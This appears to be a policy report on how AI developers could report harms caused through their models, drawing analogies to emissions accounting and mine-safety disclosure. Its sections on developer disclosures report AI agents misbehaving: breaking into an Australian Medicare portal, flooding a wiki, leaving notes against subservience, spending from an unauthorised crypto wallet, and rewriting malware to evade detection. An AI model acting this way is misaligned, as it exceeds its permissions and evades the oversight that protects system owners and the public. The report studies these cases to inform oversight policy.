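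Totals are also harder to calculate for AI harm than for emissions. Companies' Scope 3 figures overlap, but an official can add up their Scope 1 figures to get a national total. If a patient dies after a model leaves an allergy out of a summary, the developer, the software firm and the hospital might all report the death, or none of them might. An official could remove duplicates by giving each known death a reference number, but that wouldn't work for estimates, which don't refer to particular events.

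The causal link between an AI model and harm is much weaker than the link between a car and its emissions. A litre of petrol gives off about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, while the harm from a model's answer depends on what somebody does with it and whether they could have managed without it. A gang that used to write 1,000 fraudulent letters by hand might send 50,000 with a model's help. Anthropic calls this difference "uplift" and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is harder to measure across a whole economy. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026) that people may know AI can help with certain cyberattack tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

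Scope 3 accounting avoids this difficulty. Tarn reports all the emissions from its cars, whether or not the drivers would otherwise have bought another brand. A developer could likewise report every known harm in which somebody used its model. But a fraud in which a gang used the model only to correct its spelling would then count the same as one run entirely by AI agents, so the developer would also need to describe the model's role in each case.

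AI developers can claim less convincingly than carmakers that their customers' conduct is beyond their control. Merrow can suspend a customer within minutes and change the model for all its customers overnight. But a developer that has published its model's weights has less control than Tarn, which can at least recall a faulty car.

Misuse also changes faster than driving does. Tarn can estimate a car's lifetime emissions in the year of sale because the car will stay much the same. The harm a model does in its second year depends on what criminals have learned to do with it by then. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a hacking group that the company linked to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, kept rewriting it until it no longer was. A developer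 couldn't forecast that on the day of release, and by the time an annual report came out, the group would have moved on to other methods.

Finally, nobody can use Tarn's report to emit more carbon, but if a developer explains how one gang got round its safeguards, other gangs can use the explanation. Similarly, if Merrow published that it catches 80% of scam letters but only 30% of requests for malware, criminals would know that malware requests are more likely to get through. But defenders need some of the same detail. For example, Anthropic published the names of the hackers' malicious programs, which other companies can use to search for those programs.

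### What a developer can see

How much a developer knows about harm done through its customers depends mainly on how people access its model. Many customers use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that the developer runs.

| Release route | What the developer can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Whole conversations and the accounts they belong to | What users do afterwards |
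| API, records kept | Requests and answers, by business customer | Who the customer's users are and what happens to them |
| API, no records kept | Each request as it passes through | Patterns across requests, or anything it wants to check later |
| Inside another firm's product | The step of the work that reaches the model | The rest of the product and the people who rely on it |
| Downloadable weights | Some of the downloads | How people use the copies |

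A developer sees more in its own app than anywhere else. OpenAI has used AI models as judges to search millions of conversations for cases where its model broke the company's published rules on how its models should behave. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation, so OpenAI could look there first. The judges also found problems that users didn't seem to notice. But if a user follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the developer may not find out, because the conversation may just stop.

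Through an API, the developer sees the text but not the person, though it can still watch for some kinds of trouble. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for companies that build on its models, explains that OpenAI reviews what agents do in risky situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A raw count of flags would therefore be a poor measure of harm.

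The person using an account may not be the customer. In one series of break-ins that Anthropic describes, hackers stole an AI access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacks would at first have looked like a customer's activity in the developer's records.

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may not let the developer keep their data. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated checks: quick filters that screen requests and answers, slower analysis of whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. If the developer can't store anything, it has to rely mostly on the quick filters. A gang that asked for 500 polite letters one at a time would probably get through, because each letter looks harmless by itself. Even without stored data, the developer could still count and report how many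 requests its filters blocked.

When a software firm builds an AI model into its own product, the model's developer might receive a patient's notes and send back a summary. The developer wouldn't know that the software had cut off half the notes before sending them, or what the nurse did with the summary. If a cloud company runs the model for the software firm, the developer may not see the notes either.

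Developers learn almost nothing about how people use model weights once they are downloaded. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* lists a surveillance tool called "Peer Review", which monitored Western social media for posts critical of the Chinese state. OpenAI linked the tool to that state and believed it ran on Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI found the tool because one of the people building it had reportedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. Meta would have had no such clue. A download count wouldn't help much, because one copy may serve a million people while another sits unused.

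### From a sample to an estimate

Where a developer does keep records, it can estimate misuse without reading everything. Suppose Merrow has records of 10 million sessions from one quarter and wants to know how many people used its model to write scam messages. It takes a random sample of 100,000 sessions, runs a detector over them and has staff check everything the detector flags. The staff confirm 20 scams. Merrow can then calculate:

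harmful sessions = total sessions × (confirmed cases ÷ sessions checked) ÷ detection rate

The sample gives a rate of 0.02%, or 2,000 sessions out of 10 million. But the detector misses some scams, so the estimate rises to 4,000 if it catches half of them and to 2,500 if it catches 80%.

Merrow could measure the detection rate by planting known scam sessions and counting how many the detector finds. It would mostly plant the kinds of scam it already knows about, so the measured rate would probably be too high and the estimate too low. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a sample with 20 confirmed cases is consistent with a true average of about 12 to 31. If the detector catches half of scams, the real number could plausibly lie between 2,400 and 6,200.

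If the detector wrongly flags one harmless session in 2,000, it will raise about 50 false alarms in the sample along with the 20 real cases. Without staff checks to remove the false alarms, Merrow would count 70 scams and estimate a total of 14,000.

Suppose a rival also has 10 million sessions, of which 4,000 are scams, but checks only 10,000 of them with a detector that catches a quarter of scams. Its sample would contain about four scams, and it would expect to find one. It would find none more than a third of the time. If a regulator asked both companies only for confirmed cases, the rival would probably report one or none and Merrow would report 20, so the rival would seem much safer because it had checked less.

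Reporting the method solves part of this problem. If the rival found one case and published its sample size and detection rate, a reader could calculate the same estimate of 4,000 and see that it rests on a single case, which is almost no evidence. This is similar to asking Tarn for the distance it assumed. But a reader can compare that distance with national figures on how far people drive, and there are no national figures on how often people misuse language models.

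Sampling is the wrong method for finding very rare events. If one of 10 million sessions helped somebody make a nerve agent, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of including it. A developer has to screen all its traffic for dangers like that. It can't sample or screen the use of downloaded weights, because it doesn't know how many sessions there are and can't check any of them.

### What developers publish now

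Anthropic released its threat intelligence report on 10 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. They therefore don't show how common misuse is, and they leave out operations that Anthropic never noticed.

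The case studies still contain more about victims than one might expect. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks, so Anthropic could see what they were attacking. It identified more than 20 organisations that the Russian-linked group had targeted. In another case, it found that hackers had taken data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. A criminal who only asks a chatbot for advice reveals much less about the victims. As customers hand whole tasks to agents, developers will probably see more of the harm done through the models they host.

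Anthropic has also published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A company can count bans without estimating, but the count rises if more people misuse the model or if the company gets better at catching them.

OpenAI's published cases, by contrast, mostly concern what its own agents did. The company began publishing them regularly after outsiders had exposed one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the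 EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

On 16 September OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six cases. Misalignment here means that a model does something its developer did not intend and would not have wanted. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can keep cases to itself. In one of the six cases, a model in training left notes telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient to users. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

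*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a total of 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. On 26 June, for example, a model under test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this in September. The company says it has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI had complete records of these agents, so the delays suggest that finding harm among customers' agents will be slower still.

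Developers also publish general descriptions of how they detect misuse. In *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its answers to the OECD's questionnaire, OpenAI says it uses classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis. This list doesn't show how well the monitoring works.

Public databases record harms that no developer has reported, drawing mostly on the news. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The OECD's monitor files possible harms separately as "hazards". The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) explains that the monitor gave this label to OpenAI's December 2025 warning about its next models because no harm had yet occurred. These databases are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but they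 are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because an applicant who never learns that a model rejected her can't tell a journalist.

### The Medicare portal

The case that did most to make late reporting a political issue began with an agent that OpenAI itself was running. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

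Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent took both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

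OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the delay.

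| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's internal record to its email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have shortened only the middle stage, because such deadlines run from discovery. Better monitoring would have shortened the first stage, and having a named official to receive the notice, which is easy to arrange, would have shortened the last. Since nobody was killed or injured, the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident under the American state laws anyway.

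The breach also resembles Scope 1 rather than harm through a customer, because OpenAI was running the agent itself, without the usual safeguards of its public models. An exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, comes closer to harm through a customer. The institute told agents to attack a set of simulated networks, gave them live internet access and switched off the model's filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events identified involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another developer's models. The institute could see all its own logs, while each developer could have reported only on its own models.

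### Who should monitor a model after release

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm after a model is deployed, because the signs are spread among developers, cloud providers, application builders and their customers. Most research on monitoring after deployment starts from this difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information into three kinds: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harms and wider effects follow. For a hospital's summarising tool, the developer would hold most of the information on how the software firm integrates and uses the model, the firm most of the information on how people use the tool, and the hospital most of the information on its harms and wider effects.

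*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers watch for changes in the system's stability and performance, while hospitals and other adopters check whether it is safe in their daily work. Both would use what they learn to develop the next version. The paper warns that organisations store their data separately, and that privacy rules and technical differences make it hard to combine.

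Keeping reports in separate stores matters most when the harm is thinly spread. Suppose an update makes a summarising tool slightly worse, and each of 40 hospitals sees one extra error a week. Each hospital could easily put its error down to bad luck. Forty errors in the same week would point to the update, but only someone with reports from all the hospitals could see them. Sidhu and colleagues cite this kind of harm, small in each case and severe in total, as an argument for reporting every incident. The counterargument is that this would burden the officials who have to read the reports.

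*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American medical regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. Medicine has stricter regulators than most industries, so monitoring is probably less common elsewhere. The paper proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data a tool receives and a fall in its performance. For example, if a hospital opens a children's ward, a tool that summarises notes will start to receive different ones, but it may summarise them just as well. The tests should also need few cases checked by doctors, whose time is expensive.

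People will have to find some of the failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were engineering faults in systems built to be monitored, and the share would presumably be higher for harms that happen outside the system, such as a wrongly rejected application. Older safety-critical industries also routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine such industries, but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system. Regulators who also left these out might miss cases like the stolen access key.

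### A reporting boundary

The division below is this report's own analysis, and no cited source proposes it in this form. It matches what legislators could ask for to what developers can know.

| Form | What the developer would report | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Total sessions and sessions checked; accounts suspended for each kind of misuse; incidents that customers reported; share of traffic on each release route | Public |
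| Estimate with stated method | Common kinds of misuse, such as scams, on routes where the developer keeps records | Public |
| Description | Notable cases and the model's part in them; known harms inside customers' products or from downloaded weights; what the developer can't see | Public, without details that would help attackers |
| Confidential notice | Deaths, serious injuries, break-ins and near misses; new ways round safeguards; detection rates for the most dangerous uses | Government, and any organisation the model harmed |

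Counts come from the developer's own records, so an auditor could check them. Some developers already publish anonymised categories of use, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on openness, has indicators for the amount and nature of a model's use. Developers would have to estimate misuse only when it is common enough to show up in a sample. They would publish each estimate with the figures behind it, including the detection rate, how they measured that rate, and a confidence interval. They would describe harms inside customers' products without quantifying them until builders and deployers are required to send them the data to do so.

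Merrow might therefore report 15 million sessions in a quarter, 10 million with records and 5 million under no-records contracts. It would publish the 20 confirmed scams and its estimate of 4,000, with a range of 2,400 to 6,200, and state that the estimate covers two-thirds of its traffic. It would describe the audit of its recruiters' 20,000 rejected applicants and say who carried it out and that the recruiters hold the records. This would also answer part of Partnership on AI's question about where in the value chain risks concentrate.

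The share of traffic on each route is essential. If Merrow moved a troublesome customer to a no-records contract, its estimate would fall without any reduction in harm, much as Tarn could cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by selling its foundry. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to keep the same reporting boundaries from year to year, which would make such a change easier to spot.

### Objections to this boundary

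A developer that looked harder for scams could still get worse press than a rival with a weak detector, because newspapers would print its estimate of 4,000 scams and leave out the method. Regulators could set a minimum sample size and have every developer test its detector on the same hidden set of planted sessions, so that none of them used easy cases. They would have to keep updating the set as criminals changed their methods, and comparisons between developers would be unreliable until they did this well.

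The most serious gap is in reporting harm done with downloaded weights. A developer that publishes its weights would report the fewest harms even if its model did the most damage, and companies might come to see open release as a way to avoid reporting. Legislators could require such developers to do more testing before release, since they can't withdraw the model afterwards. That would make the release safer, but governments would still have to depend on police, victims and other developers to learn of later harms, as they did in the Peer Review case.

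Privacy campaigners would have good reason to dislike the sampling, because Merrow's staff would read some conversations with a companionship app that users believed were private. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have shown attackers can recover sensitive information from data with the names removed. A regulator could limit how many sessions staff read and how long the developer keeps them, but it would then have to accept wider ranges in the estimates.

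American developers might also challenge the estimates as compelled speech. Merrow's estimate of scams would be easier to defend than a Scope 3 figure because the company collected the data on its own systems. An estimate of its recruiters' errors wouldn't have that advantage, which is another reason to ask only for a description there.

Some hospitals and software firms would argue that they should report directly to their own regulators, who understand medicine better than an AI office does. They are right about individual deaths, but the developer would need to hear about them too, because a medical regulator wouldn't notice that the same model had begun making similar mistakes for lawyers and insurers. The hospital could send one notice to both with little effort.

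Others doubt that governments should put so much effort into measuring harm. Régis and her co-writers describe a guide for policymakers that recommends making society less vulnerable and limiting how far harm can spread, rather than relying only on predictions of how likely and severe harm will be. A payment network with a working backup, for example, is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Such measures don't need precise estimates, but officials still have to choose what to protect first, and even a rough count of attacks on each target would help them.

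## Are required reports informative, and do they change what companies do?

Merrow could publish the 20 scams it confirmed with its sample size and detection rate, or it could write that misuse is a risk for the whole industry. Either would count as a report. Researchers have gone through tens of thousands of climate and AI reports to find out which kind companies write, usually using a language model to sort the passages. There are fewer studies of whether emissions or injuries fell after governments made companies report them.

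### What companies wrote under voluntary climate advice

Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus and colleagues tested whether declaring support for the TCFD changed what a company published. For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), they trained a language model called ClimateBERT to recognise text that fits the TCFD's four pillars, then ran it on the annual reports of more than 800 companies that had declared support. Declaring support made little difference to what the companies disclosed. They wrote mostly about governance and risk management, and much less about strategy or about metrics and targets.

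The method measures how much of an annual report covers a subject, not whether the text is accurate. It also misses anything a company publishes only in a separate climate report. Still, the pattern fits the TCFD's finding that few companies explained how their strategies would fare in a warmer world.

In a later study of more than 14,000 annual reports from large companies, the same group scored how vague each company's climate promises were. "We will reduce our footprint" would count as vague, unlike a promise to halve a particular plant's emissions by 2030. Companies with vaguer promises tended to have faster-growing emissions, and TCFD supporters were vaguer than other companies. Companies that Climate Action 100+ had singled out for pressure were more specific. These are correlations, so the coalition may have picked companies that already had detailed plans. Bingler and colleagues concluded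 from the first study that governments should make climate reporting compulsory, and some now have.

### The first compulsory climate reports

The Singapore Exchange's *Climate Reporting Review 2025* (2026) covers 499 listed companies that had published reports by 31 July 2025, before Singapore's ISSB-based rules took effect. Reviewers checked each report for the TCFD's eleven disclosures. Among companies required to report from financial year 2023, 48% made all eleven, compared with 27% of those that were not required to report. Singapore phased in the requirement by industry, so differences between industries may explain part of the gap.

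Companies gave less detail than those totals suggest. SGX found that 97% described how the board oversees climate issues, but only 43% said how often the board hears about them. While 93% reported Scope 2 emissions, 37% reported Scope 3.

From financial year 2025, every company listed in Singapore must report its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and members of the Straits Times Index, the country's main share index, must also make the other ISSB disclosures, according to Linklaters' *ESG Quick Guide Singapore mandatory climate reporting regime*. Eco-Business' *Singapore's top listed firms face climate data gaps* describes the first year of reports as cautious and uneven. Lim's *Only 22% of Singapore-listed companies make physical climate risk disclosures in detail* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the data company MSCI found that 22% of Singapore-listed companies disclosed physical climate risks,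 such as flooding, in detail, compared with about 27% worldwide.

Yet Singapore ranked third in a November 2026 index that scored the 50 largest listed companies in each of 14 Asia-Pacific markets. Its companies averaged 84.9 out of 100, behind only those in Taiwan and South Korea. According to *Sustainability reporting largely adopted in Asia-Pacific, but gaps remain in disclosure quality* (Lim, 2026), one of the biggest gaps across the region was the lack of figures for how climate risks could affect a company's balance sheet. A company can therefore cover every topic on a checklist and still leave out the number an investor wants most. A Singaporean columnist similarly argues in *Next step in sustainability reporting* (Lim, 2026) that the country has largely settled what companies must report and now has to make the reports useful.

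By 6 May 2026, Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had received 259 of the country's first mandatory sustainability reports, 225 of them from unlisted companies. It found six recurring compliance problems (Libatique 2026, *ASIC flags six compliance gaps in Australia's first mandatory sustainability reports*). But it also thought the reports it sampled were better than earlier voluntary ones, with more information that was more consistent and easier to compare, according to *Board insights Australia's first mandatory climate disclosures*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors.

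*Australia's first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds* (Eco News, 2026) summarises a study of 26 of these reports by the consultancy Finity. Most companies had calculated the effects of climate change in detail, often by region and business unit, but published only a general conclusion. Few connected the results to their accounts, although the standard requires it. Companies also defined "long term" differently. Among mining and energy companies, four looked 5 to 12 years ahead and three looked 25, so readers couldn't compare their long-term risks. Some companies published weaker emissions targets than they had promised voluntarily, which Finity attributes partly to closer scrutiny of green claims.

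Finity sells help with these reports and drew on its work for clients, so it probably knows more than an outsider about the unpublished analysis. If it is right, the rule made managers study their risks even when they didn't publish the results. That analysis could still change what a company does. For example, a mine owner that has calculated the cost of a flood may build a higher wall without publishing the figure.

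### Which AI risks large companies name

Most large companies have no specific duty to report on AI, so their AI disclosures resemble the voluntary stage of climate reporting. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for any public acknowledgement of AI risk by 200 of the world's largest companies. They chose the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900.

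The team, mostly at the research group MIT FutureTech, gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A keyword search found about 7,000 relevant passages. A language model marked which of 24 AI risks each passage acknowledged, and a person then reviewed the result for every company and risk. When people independently labeled 500 passages, the model's labels matched theirs more closely than their labels matched one another's.

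Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a range of 54% to 70%. Each company drawn at random from the other 900 represents nine, so if about 35 of them acknowledged a risk, they represent 315 companies. Adding the 68 from the top 100 gives 383, or 38% of the thousand. A single sentence counted as acknowledging a risk, which is a very low bar.

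The team also compared companies' statements with the views of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies most often named discrimination (41% of the top 100), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%). None of the top 100 mentioned developers racing one another at the expense of safety, which the experts placed among the most severe risks. Overall, how severe the experts thought a risk was had no clear relationship to how many companies named it, though companies did name more of the risks to which experts thought their own industry was vulnerable. This pattern is roughly what the financial test of materiality would predict, because discrimination can lead to a lawsuit against the company that caused it, while the harm from a race falls on everybody.

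Of 13 listed developers of general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% (two companies) acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they weren't listed. It also leaves out documents about individual models, such as system cards, where developers discuss misalignment most. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what frontier developers disclose overall, but better evidence that a shareholder who reads only corporate documents will miss developers' discussion of misalignment.

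Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies described some measure to reduce AI risk, but rarely said which risk it was for. Only 68 had acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging a risk.

### AI in British and American annual reports

British companies must describe their principal risks every year, so their annual reports are a test of what a general duty to report risks produces. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 reports that 1,362 listed companies published from 2020 to early 2026. A keyword filter found 24,189 passages about AI. A language model labelled each passage, then rated those about risk as boilerplate, moderate or substantive.

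The statement "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate. A moderately informative disclosure names an area of risk, for example by saying that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties, but doesn't explain how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive disclosure explains both, for example by saying that the company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a particular date.

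| Year | Reports that mention AI as a risk | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The number of companies writing about AI risk grew very quickly, but the share of them writing anything specific has stayed at about a tenth since 2023. The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contain something useful, because each report gets the rating that most of its risk passages have. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counts as moderate.

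The trend is more reliable than the breakdown by kind of risk. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that one person had labelled, all from 15 large companies. The model found 97% of the risk passages, and 82% of the passages it flagged did describe a risk. Its labels matched the person's much less closely on which kind of risk a passage described. Some companies file more than one version of the same report, but counting each company once gives almost the same share mentioning AI risk in 2025.

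Companies almost never reported harm that had already happened. The model flagged passages in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read those passages, they found real incidents in four of the reports. Merrow's 20,000 rejected applicants would probably not appear in such a report, even if the company wrote at length about the risk of bias.

Disclosure also varied by the market on which a company lists. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% from companies on AIM, its junior market, which has lighter governance rules. AIM companies are smaller and may use less AI, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 30.4% of their reports described using it.

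American filings show much the same thing. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) used keyword searches and closer reading to examine more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies. The share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many wrote in general terms or said little about what they were doing to reduce the risks. The percentages aren't strictly comparable with the British ones because the two teams searched for different terms.

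General duties under existing law got AI into about two-fifths of annual reports in five years without a special rule, which is a fair point for those who think existing law is enough. But readers learned little from most of those mentions. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may lack the systems to say more, may fear lawsuits if they are specific, or may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they have noticed it. Annual reports may also be a poor place for detail. A company that lacks systems might improve with time, while one that fears lawsuits would need either a rule that demands specifics or protection for honest mistakes.

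### How to isolate the effect of reporting

Emissions may fall after a reporting law for reasons that have nothing to do with it, such as cheaper gas or a recession. Researchers therefore look for similar companies that the law didn't cover and compare the change in each group. This method is called difference in differences:

effect = change among companies that must report − change among similar companies that need not

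If emissions fall by 15% at companies under a new rule and by 7% at comparable companies elsewhere, the method attributes the difference of eight percentage points to the rule. It assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar trends before the rule took effect.

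Britain has required quoted companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Benedikt Downar, Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues compared these companies with others in Europe, using verified plant-level emissions from the EU's carbon market from before and after the rule. Emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins.

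The main worry about this result is that something else affecting the British companies in the same year may explain it. In April 2013 Britain began charging power stations a carbon tax on top of the European price, so a researcher has to check that power stations don't account for the result.

Two American studies use the Environmental Protection Agency's reporting programme, which covers facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. Facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the agency didn't publish the first figures until January 2012. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), Sorabh Tomar found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after publication. The delay helps separate the effect of publishing from the effect of measuring, because managers already knew their own figures before publication let them and everyone else see those of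 other facilities.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang compared power plants that had to report their emissions with plants that didn't, using other official data that covered both. The reporting plants lowered their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others. But companies that owned both kinds of plant moved some emissions to the plants that didn't report.

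For example, a company might own one plant that emits 60,000 tonnes and reports its emissions, and another that emits 15,000 and doesn't. If it moves generation that produces 6,000 tonnes to the smaller plant, it reports a 10% cut, while its total stays at 75,000. If the smaller plant is less efficient, the total rises. Either outcome would look like a success in a study that covers only reporting facilities.

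AI developers could do something similar. State laws cover models trained above a computing threshold, so a developer could serve its riskiest customers with a model trained just below that threshold and have less to report.

### What made companies respond

The emissions studies agree closely on the size of the effect but less on why companies acted.

Measurement alone doesn't explain the British result, since the plants in the European carbon market already had verified figures. The new rule gave shareholders and directors a company-wide total. Tomar's evidence suggests that comparison with peers leads to cuts. If a cement works learns that it emits a fifth more per tonne than its neighbour, its managers know a lower figure is possible and might act on that even if no investor notices.

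Yang and colleagues found a stronger effect at plants owned by publicly listed companies, which suggests that investors, or the publicity that comes with being listed, also mattered. However, investors told Gosling and colleagues that they had achieved little. Both may be true, because a 7% cut could come from better maintenance and small efficiencies, while the investors at the workshops hoped companies would change their business.

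The closest precedent for reporting harm to people comes from mining. A 2010 American law requires companies that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published those records on a website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC to mines whose owners didn't. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the law, while output per worker fell by about 1%. Putting these public records where shareholders and directors would see them seems to have been enough to improve safety.

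The mine-safety evidence supports the case for AI reports to investors more than the climate studies do, because the people who benefited were miners, not shareholders. It also shows that a report can be useful without measuring every kind of harm in the same unit. Readers can compare two mines on safety citations and on injuries, even though neither can be converted into the other.

### Would AI reports need a common number?

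Companies can compare themselves with peers only if their figures mean the same thing, at least within one kind of harm. Merrow and a rival could learn from each other's rate of scams per million sessions if both measured it with the same test, but they could learn very little from statements that each takes fraud seriously. Investors and the public may need less precise information to put pressure on a company, since a single shocking case can cause it trouble without any comparison. OpenAI, for example, began to publish regular accounts of its agents' misbehaviour after outside researchers exposed one episode, not because it had compared itself with a rival.

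A company can't easily lower its emissions figure or its count of mine citations by looking less hard. Government inspectors write the citations, and fuel use determines most of a power plant's emissions. But Merrow could lower its count of scams by weakening its detector. A rule that required companies to report a comparable number without an outside check could therefore make safety worse.

Companies can also improve an accurate number in harmful ways. In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons responded by choosing healthier patients, and that outcomes for sicker ones got worse. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but not well enough to prevent this. An AI developer that had to publish deaths linked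 to its model might stop serving hospitals and crisis lines, which would then turn to a less careful supplier. Adjusting for how risky a developer's customers are would be much harder than adjusting for how ill patients are.

Saeri and colleagues rely on the British study to argue that AI reporting should develop as climate reporting did, from voluntary documents to measurement, then a common framework, then a legal duty. They propose that all large companies report on a small core of AI risks, and on further risks according to their industry and their role in the supply chain. A bank would report on AI-enabled fraud, and a bank that runs AI agents would also report on how those agents interact. Companies would have to say which safeguard addresses which risk, so reports would no longer list safeguards without naming the risks, and they would be easier to compare. But the reports would still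 be mostly descriptive, and the studies that found changes in conduct all involved numbers.

An 8% cut in emissions is valuable because each tonne does about the same damage. But if reporting reduced a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, the chance would still be 0.92%. All four studies of emissions and mines measured outcomes at the reporting company's own sites, so they give no direct evidence that a company that reports harm caused by its customers will reduce that harm.

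### California since January 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the first public dispute over it came within weeks. Fortune reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk for cyberattacks, and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework called for in such a model. OpenAI said that it had complied and that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

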